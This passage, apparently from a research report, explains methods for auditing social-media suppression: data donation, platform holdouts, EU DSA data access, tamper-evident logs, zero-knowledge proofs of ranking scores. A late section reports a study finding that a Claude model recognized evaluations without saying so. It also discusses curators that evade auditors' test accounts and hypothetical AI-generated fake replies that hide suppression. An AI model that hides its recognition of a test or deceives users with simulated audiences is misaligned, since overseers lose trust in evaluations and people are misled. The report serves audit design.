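People who agree to donate their feeds differ from typical users. In Milli's study, 53% of donors were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of regular Twitter users in a national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Of the 6,043 people who completed Gauthier's first survey, only 13% ran the extension, even though the researchers offered to pay them extra.

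*Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) cites research finding that people were more likely to donate if they trusted the researchers and distrusted Facebook. Distrustful users may also be more likely to suspect suppression, so a panel of volunteers could give a poor estimate of how common it is. Comparing A and B within each donor's feed reduces this problem because the same people supply both figures, but the result may not apply to people who refused to take part.

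Donors can consent to sharing their own data, but they can't consent for the people whose posts appear in their feeds. A feed may contain posts from private accounts, photographs of children or replies by people who have never heard of the study. Screen recordings can also capture private messages and bank notifications. Milli and colleagues collected only public tweets. This protected people with private accounts, but the study could not detect suppression of their posts.

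Removing a donor's name is not enough to make the donor anonymous. The Horus donors followed an average of 682 accounts each, and few people are likely to share the same combination. Gauthier's extension saved the feed to a file on the donor's computer, and the donor then chose whether to upload it. The researchers asked separately for permission to use the donor's X username.

A narrow audit can collect much less data. Software on the donor's device could count the posts by A and B and send the researchers only those two counts. The researchers would not see the rest of the feed, but they also could not go back to it to test an explanation they thought of later.

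### Finding donors who follow a small account

Data donation works best for large accounts, because few donors in a general panel will follow any particular small one. The 463 Horus donors followed 182,000 accounts, but only 42,000 had more than one follower among the donors, and only 14,000 had at least three. On a platform with 50 million users, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of following an author with 1,000 followers. A panel of 5,000 random donors would probably contain none of that author's followers, and a panel of a million would contain about 20.

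An author like Ana would have to recruit from among her own followers. If she asks for volunteers in a post, the followers she most needs, those who never receive her posts, will not see the request. She could instead pick names at random from her follower list and contact them by direct message or email. It would also be better for someone else to collect the records, since her followers may not want her to know what they read.

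If 50 of Ana's 1,000 followers, chosen at random, donated their feeds, and the platform hid her posts from only one follower, there would be a 5% chance that the 50 included that follower. Ana already suspects it is Dev, so she can ask him directly.

Dev should first check that he has not muted Ana. He can then choose 40 other accounts he follows that post about as often as she does and that he reacts to as rarely, and record both his ranked and chronological feeds for the next month. He needs new data because her past absence from his feed is what made him suspicious.

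Suppose Ana's posts appear in Dev's chronological feed but never in his ranked one, while all 40 of the other accounts appear in the ranked feed at least once. If X's software treated all 41 accounts alike, the chance that Ana would be the only one missing would be at most 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. That would be good evidence that the software treats Ana differently in Dev's feed. The cause could be a rule against her or a prediction that her posts in particular would bore him.

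## Evidence that needs the platform's cooperation

Only the platform can find out whether Ana's posts are missing from Dev's feed because of a rule or because the system predicts that they would bore Dev. It can do this because it can switch the rule off for some viewers and see what changes.

### Why random assignment works

Researchers without that power have to compare posts that already differ. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) grouped tweets by toxicity, political bias and whether the author was verified, to compare similar ones. But an unmeasured trait could still explain a gap, as it could in the studies of links on X.

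If a platform randomly chooses which viewers a rule applies to, the two groups will on average be alike in interests, age, habits and every other trait, including those nobody has thought of. Any difference in what they see must then come from the rule or from chance, and the auditor can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

### Twitter's holdout

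When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed. This group was a holdout, a set of users that a platform excludes from a ranking system to measure the system's effect. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared the holdout, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed.

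For any set of tweets $T$, the researchers counted the people in each group who encountered at least one of them. An encounter meant that at least half of the tweet was visible on the person's screen for half a second. The amplification ratio compares the two groups, after allowing for their sizes:

$$a(T)=\frac{\text{people reached in the ranked group}/N_{\text{ranked}}}{\text{people reached in the holdout}/N_{\text{holdout}}}-1$$

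If a tweet reaches 2% of the ranked group and 1% of the holdout, its amplification is 100%. A negative figure means fewer people saw the tweet than would have in a chronological feed.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

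All of these parties reached more people with ranking than without it. Labour was at a disadvantage to the Conservatives, but ranking did not suppress it relative to a chronological feed.

Amplification varied far more between individual politicians than between parties. Ranking amplified some politicians by up to 400% and reduced the reach of others, and the researchers found no statistically significant link between a politician's party and their amplification. Party totals can still differ, because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach 100 people in the holdout, with no overlap, and each reach 200 people in a ranked group of the same size. Each has an amplification of 100%. If they reach the same 200 people in the ranked group, the party's total reach stays at 200 and its amplification is 0%. If they reach 400 different people, the party's amplification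 is 100%.

Ranking influenced both groups, because people in the holdout could see tweets that people with ranked feeds had reposted. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the measured effects too small. They did not establish why the right gained more.

Twitter applied its content restrictions in the same way to both groups, which is a more important limit for studying suppression. If a label halved a tweet's reach from 2% to 1% in the ranked group and from 1% to 0.5% in the holdout, its amplification would still be 100%. The study therefore measured the effect of personalized ranking but could not have detected most of the penalties that people call shadowbans.

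### A holdout for suppression

To measure a penalty, a platform would need to leave people or posts out of the penalty itself, as Nextdoor did with its filter for offensive posts. It could randomize in three ways:

| What the platform leaves out at random | What the comparison measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of viewers, for whom the rule never applies | How much the rule removes from people's feeds | The effect on one small author |
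| 5% of labelled posts, which get no penalty | How much reach the penalty costs a post | A loss that falls on only a few viewers |
| Some author-viewer pairs, or some days for one pair | Whether the rule keeps an author from a particular viewer | Effects that build up slowly, such as lost followers |

The platform would first name the rule and publish an analysis plan. It would then assign the holdout at random and record which posts each viewer was eligible to see and which appeared on their screen. It would then publish the difference in reach, with confidence intervals, for different types of authors and viewers.

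An auditor could learn little about Ana alone from a holdout of viewers. If she has 1,000 followers, a 1% holdout will contain about ten of them. If a post reaches four of those ten but only 30% of the rest, chance could easily explain the gap. The same gap across 1,000 authors with the same label would be very hard to explain by chance.

The platform could test for suppression between a single pair of users by switching the rule on and off. Suppose it switches off any rule against Ana in Dev's feed on 20 randomly chosen days out of 40, and her posts appear there on eight days, all of them days without the rule. If the rule made no difference, a split that one-sided would occur about 0.3% of the time. Ana and Dev cannot run this test themselves. It would distinguish a rule against Ana from a prediction that her posts would bore Dev, as long as one day's feed did not affect the next.

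The platform could also rerun its software on a stored copy of the same posts, with and without the rule, and compare the two rankings. Unlike a holdout, this doesn't expose anyone to posts the rule is meant to hide, so it is safer for testing rules against serious abuse. But it can't show how people would have reacted to the hidden posts or where those posts would have spread.

Outsiders to such an experiment have to trust that the platform assigned people at random, recorded exposures correctly and published all its results. Even an honest platform can make mistakes. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had given to researchers left out about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had noticed the problem by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published.

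The comparison group can also change without outsiders knowing. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta compared Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one. Other researchers later pointed out that Facebook introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so the ranked feed was not the usual one. An agreement to run a holdout should require a dated list of changes to the ranking system and let someone outside the company inspect the raw logs.

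### Requesting data under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under paragraph 12, they can ask the platform directly for public data. Paragraph 4 covers private data, and a national regulator decides who gets it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for private data and has applied since 29 October 2025.

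Ana could not apply for private data herself. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. They don't have to be based in the EU, but their project must help people understand a "systemic risk" there or a platform's efforts to reduce one. Suppression could qualify as a risk to freedom of expression, non-discrimination or elections, but a dispute about one author's reach probably would not.

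The regulation's introductory text lists examples of data researchers can request: records of the content each user was shown, data used to personalize recommendations, records of moderated posts, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform tries different versions of a feature on different users. An audit of suppression would ideally combine all four. Researchers could then fill in many rows of a table like Ana's and see which labels applied to the missing posts.

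The steps are as follows:

1. Check whether public data would be enough. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says applicants must do this first. Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish media regulator, which handles most of the large platforms because they have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

2. Choose the data. Platforms should publish catalogues of what they hold, but researchers may ask for data that isn't listed.

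3. Apply through the EU's online portal, either to the regulator in the researcher's own country or to the one where the platform is based. The second of these makes the decision in every case.

4. Wait for the decision. The regulator has 80 working days to send the platform a formal request for the data or explain to the researchers why it will not, although it can take longer if it gives reasons.

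5. Deal with objections. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request, for example because the data does not exist, and can propose mediation. Commercial secrecy may justify tighter security but is not an automatic reason for refusal. In Ireland the platform can also appeal, according to Mondaq.

6. Analyse the data, which the platform may either send to the researchers or let them use only inside a secure computer system.

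As soon as the portal opened, Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal moderation guidelines. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven criteria, including proof that the applicants qualified as researchers. They had full-time university jobs but had submitted documents in a language the Irish authority does not officially use.

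The applicants had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to cover the case, but the regulator's opinion was not binding. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data-protection officer from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial and noted that researchers who want to compare several platforms must apply separately for each.

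A successful application could still produce data too coarse to reveal personalized suppression. The law does not define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by offering only aggregated, anonymized and predefined datasets. A file with each post's total views by country would help an auditor look for a block in one country, but it would not show that Dev never receives Ana's posts.

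The Commission added Reddit to the growing list of platforms in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Researchers could therefore ask Reddit for records of removed comments, which outside tools have struggled to find since it restricted access.

### Yearly audits under Article 37

Article 37 requires the same large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand access to data and premises. For each obligation, it gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The platform must publish the report but may remove confidential parts. A firm cannot do the audit if it sold the platform certain other services in the previous year, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

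An Article 37 auditor can see records that no researcher has so far obtained under Article 40. But the audit tests whether the platform obeys the DSA, which does not forbid demotion. A platform that demotes many posts and properly notifies their authors could pass.

An auditor who checks for Article 17 notices by sampling posts from the platform's list of restrictions will miss any penalty that the platform records as ordinary ranking. A better method would be to start from all posts, select those whose scores fell sharply after a label or a rule change, and investigate why.

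The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. The independence rules reduce the resulting conflict of interest, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to accept the platform's definitions.

### Enforcement against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. One of the three breaches was obstructing researchers who wanted public data. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* reports that X's terms prohibited them from scraping (collecting data from web pages automatically) and that its official application process created further obstacles. The other two breaches concerned paid blue checkmarks and X's archive of advertisements, and none of the three concerned demotion.

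X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial", Brussels Signal (2026) reports. X, its parent company and Elon Musk each challenged the fine in February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. The parent company asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, or at least the fine.

X has nevertheless agreed to process researchers' applications faster, provide public data for free and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping it, under a plan that the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an outside audit of them. A board of national regulators had judged X's audit measures, and therefore the whole plan, insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*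 (2026). The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

A separate Commission inquiry into X, open since December 2023, bears more directly on what people see. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and preserve records of future changes. In January 2026 it extended the inquiry to X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, its AI model, and opened an investigation into sexualized images that Grok had made of real people. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle (2026) still described the Grok investigation as a test of the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

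In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed broke the DSA by drawing people into "rabbit holes" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). That case is about feeds showing people too much harmful material. An investigation into missing posts would need different evidence, because the Commission would have to establish what the feed would otherwise have contained.

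French prosecutors are investigating X under criminal law, partly over alleged abuse of its algorithms. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). By late August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, had made the same demand about Musk in a forthcoming book, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026).

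A search can recover internal messages and software that no researcher could obtain, and a message ordering staff to demote an author would be direct evidence of intent. But the judges are investigating possible crimes, and much of what they find may stay secret for years. The allegations also cover material X allegedly promoted and Grok's output, so the case may never address whether X suppressed ordinary authors.

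### Auditing without permission

Most of the audits in the earlier sections did not need the platform's consent, but some of their methods break its terms of service. Platforms have responded by closing accounts, threatening researchers and suing them.

Two data-donation projects ended or lost access in 2021. AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, had recruited about 1,500 volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded their Instagram feeds. AlgorithmWatch shut the project down after Facebook said the extension broke its terms and, according to the nonprofit, threatened "more formal engagement". Weeks later, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected political advertisements from volunteers. Facebook cited a privacy order by the US Federal Trade Commission, but an agency official replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making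 exceptions for good-faith research.

In 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped tweets for reports on hate speech. A US judge dismissed the case in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. Even an auditor who wins such a case may face large legal costs.

The legal risk depends on the method. In 2020 a US federal court held that creating fake accounts to study discrimination, in breach of a website's terms, did not violate the country's main anti-hacking law. But such a breach can still lead to a civil claim. The data company hiQ Labs persuaded an appeals court that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not count as hacking. In 2022 it lost on LinkedIn's contract claim, partly because its contractors had used fake accounts, and agreed to a judgment of $500,000.

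Since November 2024, X's terms have also required anyone who views or requests more than a million posts in a day to pay $15,000 per million posts. Ye and colleagues' 120 test accounts together collected about 200,000 posts a day, so they would have stayed below that limit.

Researchers in the EU are better protected when they collect public data, because Article 40 obliges large platforms to provide it. It is much less clear that this protects test accounts, since a feed that X builds for one logged-in account is arguably not public, and X's promise to the Commission covers scraping public data but not creating fake users. Data donation has a firmer legal basis, because people have a right to a copy of their own data and can share it.

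An auditor can lower the risk by using official exports where they are good enough, collecting only the posts the audit needs, and getting legal advice before creating accounts. Publishing an extension's source code also lets others check a platform's privacy concerns against what the extension collects.

### Public logs of restrictions

All the evidence described so far requires either trusting a platform's records or doing without them. Cryptography can make some records harder to falsify. One option is a public log where a platform can add entries but can't delete them without being detected.

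Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent certificates, the files that prove a website's identity. In 2015 Google used them to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. A log of restrictions could work in a similar way:

1. Whenever the platform restricts a post, it writes an entry with the post's number, the restriction and the time. It adds a secret random value, which it gives only to the author, and publishes only a hash of the result. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the original.

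2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. Each step is $h_{\text{parent}}=H(h_{\text{left}}\,\|\,h_{\text{right}})$, where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that one code follows the other.

3. It signs and publishes the final hash, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

4. To check an entry, the author's app needs only the hashes that lie alongside its path to the root. A log of a billion entries requires about 30 of them, or less than a kilobyte.

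5. Users and independent organisations compare the roots they have received.

The last step detects a platform that keeps two logs. The platform might show Ana a log with no restriction on her post and show a regulator a log that includes the restriction. The two roots would then differ, and because the platform had signed both, anyone with both roots could prove that it had lied.

If one user in 1,000 received a false copy, comparing the copies of 100 random users would have only about a 10% chance of finding one. A better method is for every app to check its root automatically against those held by several independent organisations, which would detect even a false copy sent to one person.

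The entries take little computing power, but privacy and timing are harder to handle. Spammers could use entries that appeared promptly to learn which messages trigger a filter, so a platform might insist on a delay. If it published an entry without the random value, outsiders could guess post numbers and find out who had been restricted.

A log cannot prove that the platform recorded every restriction. The platform could include an entry for every post and give authors a signed statement when their post has no restriction, but that statement could be false. Ana could still compare the statement with Dev's feed and produce it in court. Certificate logs work partly because some browsers reject unlogged certificates. Nothing comparable forces a platform to log a demotion, since the feed works equally well without the log entry.

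### Open post streams

Outsiders cannot usually list the posts that could have appeared in a feed. On Bluesky, a social network built on an open system called the AT Protocol, they can. Each author's posts are in a public store, which the author's software signs, and Bluesky broadcasts new posts from these stores in a continuous stream that anyone can record. An auditor could use it to check Dev's feed as follows:

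1. Record the stream for a week and keep every post by the accounts Dev follows.

2. Remove posts that he should not see. Blocks are public on Bluesky, but Dev has to supply his mutes and content settings.

3. Have Dev record his feed over the same period.

4. List the posts that were eligible but did not appear, then look up any labels on them. Bluesky's moderation labels are public as well.

The Following feed is chronological, so an eligible post should appear if Dev scrolls far enough. If 500 posts were eligible and 497 appeared, the auditor would have only three to investigate. But in a feed that recommends posts from the whole network, millions of posts are eligible and nearly all will be missing for ordinary reasons, so the auditor would need the comparisons between similar authors described in the previous section.

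The stream has already made one kind of personalized suppression visible. In April 2025, a Turkish free-speech group reported that Bluesky had restricted 72 accounts in Turkey at the government's request. Bluesky's own app used country-specific labels to hide some of these accounts from users in Turkey. Their posts stayed in the stream, and people could still read them in apps that did not apply those labels.

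A small research group can record the stream. In 2024 a Bluesky engineer said the full stream was more than 200 gigabytes a day during a surge in use, and a compressed version with only posts was less than one gigabyte a day. If Bluesky left a post out of the stream, an auditor could find the omission by fetching the author's store directly, since the author may keep it on a server that Bluesky does not run.

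An open stream shows what was available, but not why a feed ranked it as it did. A recommendation feed's operator can keep its software private and show an auditor's account a different feed from the one Dev sees. X, Instagram and TikTok offer the public no equivalent stream, though researchers could request much of the same data from them under Article 40.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a ranking score

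Even with a list of eligible posts, an outsider can't tell whether the platform used the ranking model it claims to use. Publishing the model would help, but X has kept its full model private. A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check which model was used while the model stays private. It is a file that lets anyone verify that a statement is true without seeing the private information behind it.

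For ranking, the private information is the model's weights $w$, the numbers it learned in training. The platform would follow these steps:

1. Publish a commitment, $C=H(w\,\|\,r)$, where $r$ is a secret random number. The platform can't later switch to different weights without changing $C$. It can put $C$ in a public log, so that everyone sees the same commitment.

2. Commit in the same way to the data it used for a particular post and viewer, $x_{vp}$.

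3. Calculate the post's score, $s=f_w(x_{vp})$, and produce a proof that the score comes from the committed model and data.

4. Send the score and the proof to the viewer, whose software can check them.

Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed this for Twitter in 2023, after the company published part of its ranking code. In 2024, Kang, Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and others described ZkAudit, a system that can also prove facts about how a model was trained. They tested it on simple recommender systems and image classifiers, and showed how it could support audits for censorship.

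Producing a proof takes far more computing than calculating the score. Twitter's 2023 system ranked about 1,500 candidates each time someone opened the feed. If each proof took one minute, proving every score would take 25 hours of computing each time. Proofs for a larger model, such as X's Grok-based one, would generally take more computing.

Spot checks take less work than proving every score. The platform commits to all its scores, and an auditor then picks some at random for it to prove. If the platform had falsified 1% of them, checking 300 would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, and would take five hours. The platform must commit first because, if it knew which scores the auditor would check, it could falsify the others.

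A valid proof does not mean the model is fair. The platform could commit to a model that gives Ana a low score because of who she is, and then prove that it calculated that score correctly. It could also feed the model false data, such as an undeserved spam label. A filter might also remove her post before ranking, leaving no score to prove.

The auditor can narrow these gaps by asking for more proofs. To test a label, for example, the platform could prove the score of the same post for the same viewer with the label and without it:

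$$\Delta=f_w(x_{vp}\text{ with label})-f_w(x_{vp}\text{ without label})$$

If the score is 0.2 with the label and 0.8 without it, the label caused the difference. If both scores are 0.2, the label did not affect this score, though a later filter might still act on the label. The auditor could also ask for proof that every post in Dev's open stream entered the ranking and that the software sorted the scores correctly.

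None of these proofs shows what appeared on Dev's screen. His app could receive an honest ranking with Ana's post in third place and still leave the post out or put it behind a prompt. To check for this, Dev would have to record his screen and compare the recording with the ranking the platform had committed to.

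## How the methods hold up when a capable AI does the curating

Nearly all the audits of X described above used data from before January 2026, when X published a ranking system built on its AI model Grok. General-purpose AI models now also run personal assistants that read people's messages and browse the web for them. An AI curator is a recommender or assistant in which such a model reads content and decides what a person sees.

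### What is already in use

X writes in the notes to its code that it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the For You feed. A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers choose and calculate themselves, such as how often an author posts. The ranking model instead learns from each viewer's history of likes, replies and other reactions. The software still uses some written rules to filter posts, lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

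X adapted the type of neural network used in Grok-1 to predict how a viewer will react to a post. "Grok-based" is easy to misread as meaning that a chatbot reads each post and decides who should see it, but the notes do not describe that. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, calls Grok's role in the ranking unclear.

X uses language models to check replies for coordinated spam, but Onyx Digital Intelligence found that ordinary code can overrule the model. The code discards the result if the model flags only one post, if the newest reply isn't among those flagged, or if the author of the original post has already replied to the suspected account. The check skips conversations started by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers.

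Personal agents have spread quickly since the summer. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots can browse, send email and make purchases for their users, and that a $20 monthly subscription has included them since 2 December. Dots and Meta's rival agent Muse can access emails, logins and calendars, according to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026). *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working while its user is away. None of these reports describes an agent hiding a particular author's posts.

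### Learned preferences leave no rule to disclose

A post's score on X falls if the model predicts that the viewer will report it, mark it "not interested", or mute or block its author. As PPC Land (2026) points out, borderline content can therefore rank lower without breaking any rule.

Suppose a few hundred organized users report everything Ana posts. The model could learn to predict reports from similar viewers who have never heard of the campaign, and move her posts down in their feeds. X would have no label or rule to disclose, and could argue that it had imposed no restriction that Article 17 of the DSA requires it to explain. X's design allows this, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

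Researchers have documented a different learned effect on X. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the Stanford AI institute HAI, describes a study that asked 715 randomly selected users about their personal values and then compared their For You and Following feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in For You than posts that matched them.

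The researchers attribute the effect to the system treating every reaction as interest, even though people often react to posts because they disagree with them. This could happen without anyone at X intending it. The study does not show how much of the effect comes from ranking, and neither does Morosini and colleagues' comparison of the same two feeds.

Learned preferences also make a platform's denials less informative. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's engineers cannot fully understand. An engineer could truthfully say that no rule penalizes Ana even if the model gives her posts low scores in thousands of feeds.

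Methods that measure exposure, such as randomizing which of Ana's posts contain a link or having donors record their feeds, can still detect the loss whether it comes from a rule or a prediction. Explaining a loss that comes from a prediction is harder because there is no rule for the platform to switch off. The auditor must instead name an input or some training data to remove. For example, the platform could train a second model without any data on reports and compare how both models rank Ana's posts.

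### When the curator recognizes the auditor

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release study of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which found cases where the model recognized an evaluation but did not mention it. An auditor who read only the model's answers in those cases would not have known that it recognized the test.

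That finding concerns a language model under evaluation, not a recommender deciding what to show a test account. But a platform that wanted to show auditors a clean feed wouldn't need a model that understood what an audit was, because platforms already look for automated accounts. Similarly, the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution while the tests lasted.

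A recommender could also treat test accounts differently without anyone planning it. If an account never likes or skips anything, the model has little data to personalize with and may fall back on popular posts. That account would then not be subject to suppression that depends on a viewer's interests.

Recognition greatly reduces the value of test accounts. If a platform hides a post from 1% of viewers, 120 independent accounts have about a 70% chance of including at least one affected viewer. If the platform recognizes 90% of the accounts and treats them normally, only 12 can still reveal anything:

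$$1-0.99^{12}\approx 11\%$$

A clean result also proves much less, because the upper limit on the share of viewers affected rises from about 2.5% with 120 useful accounts to about 22% with 12. The auditor could restore the original 70% by running 1,200 accounts, but only if the platform still recognized no more than 90% of them. If it recognized all of them, adding more would not help.

Auditors can check whether a platform recognizes test accounts and exempts them from suppression by comparing their feeds with feeds donated by similar real users. Suppose the platform hides all of an author's posts from 10% of real viewers, and ordinary ranking shows each post to 60% of the others. A post would then reach 54% of donors. If the platform recognized 90% of the test accounts and hid nothing from them, the post would reach 59.4% of test accounts. The auditor would need about 1,300 donors and 1,300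 test accounts to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

Tracking 20 posts by the same author makes the comparison far easier. A viewer with a 60% chance of receiving each post would almost never miss all 20, so about 10% of donors would receive none of them, compared with 1% of test accounts. About 100 donors and 100 test accounts would be enough to detect that difference. The donors' histories must resemble the test accounts' histories, or ordinary personalization could explain the gap.

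### Suppression that leaves group averages even

An audit can wrongly conclude that a platform is neutral because it restricts left-wing and right-wing accounts at the same rate. *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) uses a simulation to show why.

Each simulated user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and each post they see from someone with a similar opinion pulls theirs slightly towards the author's. The platform can weaken the connection between any author and any follower:

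$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=\sum_j\lambda_{ji}(1-u_{ji})\,f(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

$\theta_i$ is the follower's opinion, $\theta_j$ is the author's, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is how often the author posts to that follower. The platform sets $u_{ji}$ anywhere from 0 (no suppression) to 1 (the follower sees nothing from that author). The function $f$ moves the follower's opinion toward the author's by 0.003 times the gap between the two, but only if the gap is 0.1 or less. If a follower at 0.60 sees a post from an author at 0.55, the follower's opinion falls by 0.00015.

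To push opinion upwards, the platform lets through only the posts that would pull followers' opinions up. It adds no content of its own, so it cannot push anyone past the most extreme opinion already in the network.

Chen and Zaman tested this on two networks of 30,000 real Twitter users, one discussing the 2016 US election and the other the French Gilets Jaunes ("Yellow Vests") protests. They recalculated the blocking every day for a simulated year and limited its average strength to 5%. In the US network, that equals completely blocking about 42,000 of the 844,563 follower connections. Average opinion ended 9% higher in the US network and 12% higher in the French one than it would have without blocking. When the goal was to drive opinions apart, their variance ended 40% higher in the US network and 60% higher in the French one.

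The restrictions did not look biased in favour of the side the platform was promoting. In the US network, the platform restricted Republicans slightly more often than Democrats at the start, even though it was trying to move opinion towards Donald Trump. In the French network, it was trying to increase support for the protesters but restricted their supporters at nearly three times the rate of their opponents.

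A small example in the same paper shows how this is possible. Eleven users stand in a line, with opinions rising from 0 to 1, and each exchanges posts with their neighbours. To raise the average opinion, the platform stops each user's posts from reaching the neighbour with the higher opinion. This restricts everyone except the user with the highest opinion, so a count of restricted users includes nearly everyone on both sides, even though all ten blocked connections run from a lower opinion to a higher one.

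Auditors should therefore examine author-viewer pairs. For each missing post, they can estimate whether it would have pulled the viewer's opinion up or down. If both directions were equally likely, 20 independent pairs would split 16 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. The two directions may not be equally likely in a real feed, so auditors also need the split among similar posts that did arrive.

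The simulation may overstate how hard detection would be. It counts a user as restricted if even one follower misses some of that user's posts. An audit that measured how much reach each user lost might reveal more. Suppression also had very little effect unless the platform could block at least half of an author's posts to a chosen follower. Someone in Dev's position would then have a long run of missing posts, which a donated feed can reveal.

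Real people may also respond less predictably than simulated ones. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, turning on the For You feed made users' political opinions more conservative, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026). But Ibrahim and Girmay note that in the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram, switching people to a chronological feed had very little effect on their attitudes, even though it greatly changed what they saw.

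There is no public evidence that any platform has used a policy like the one Chen and Zaman simulated. Such a policy wouldn't require a capable AI, because they calculated the blocking with linear programming, a standard way to find the best allocation within fixed limits. A capable model could, however, make the policy more precise by estimating each user's opinions from their posts.

### Simulated readers

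Authors often notice suppression because people stop replying. A platform that hides an author from everyone else could remove that clue by having AI models write admiring replies. Internet users call this hypothetical practice "heavenbanning," and no platform is known to use it.

AI accounts already reply to people on X. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the check for reply spam excludes two of them, Grok and Gork. Both reply publicly under their own names, which is very different from secretly impersonating an audience.

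If a platform simulated an audience, the author's view counts, likes and replies would be useless as evidence. Ana's randomized experiment would fail too, because the platform would supply the results. It could even vary them realistically, so that some of her posts appeared to do better than others.

Comparing screens would still work against the simplest version, in which only Ana can see the artificial replies. They will be missing when she opens the conversation from an unconnected account. If the platform invents a reply from someone she knows, she can phone that person and ask whether they wrote it.

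A platform that shows the artificial replies to everyone is harder to catch. Ana could randomly pick 20 of the accounts that reply to her and try to confirm that each belongs to a real person. The chance that all 20 are real would be about one in a million if half of her repliers were artificial, and 12% if 10% were. An email wouldn't prove that someone is real, since an AI can write one, and a real person may refuse to identify themselves to protect their privacy.

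To help check her reach, Ana can post a link to a page she controls outside the platform and compare the number of visits with the clicks the platform reports. But AI agents also open web pages, so visits are weaker evidence than a conversation with someone who read the post.

### Why personal agents are harder to audit

Suppose Dev stops opening X and asks his Dot for a morning summary of anything interesting. Ana writes a post he would have liked, but the summary leaves it out. X has not restricted the post, so its records would show nothing wrong.

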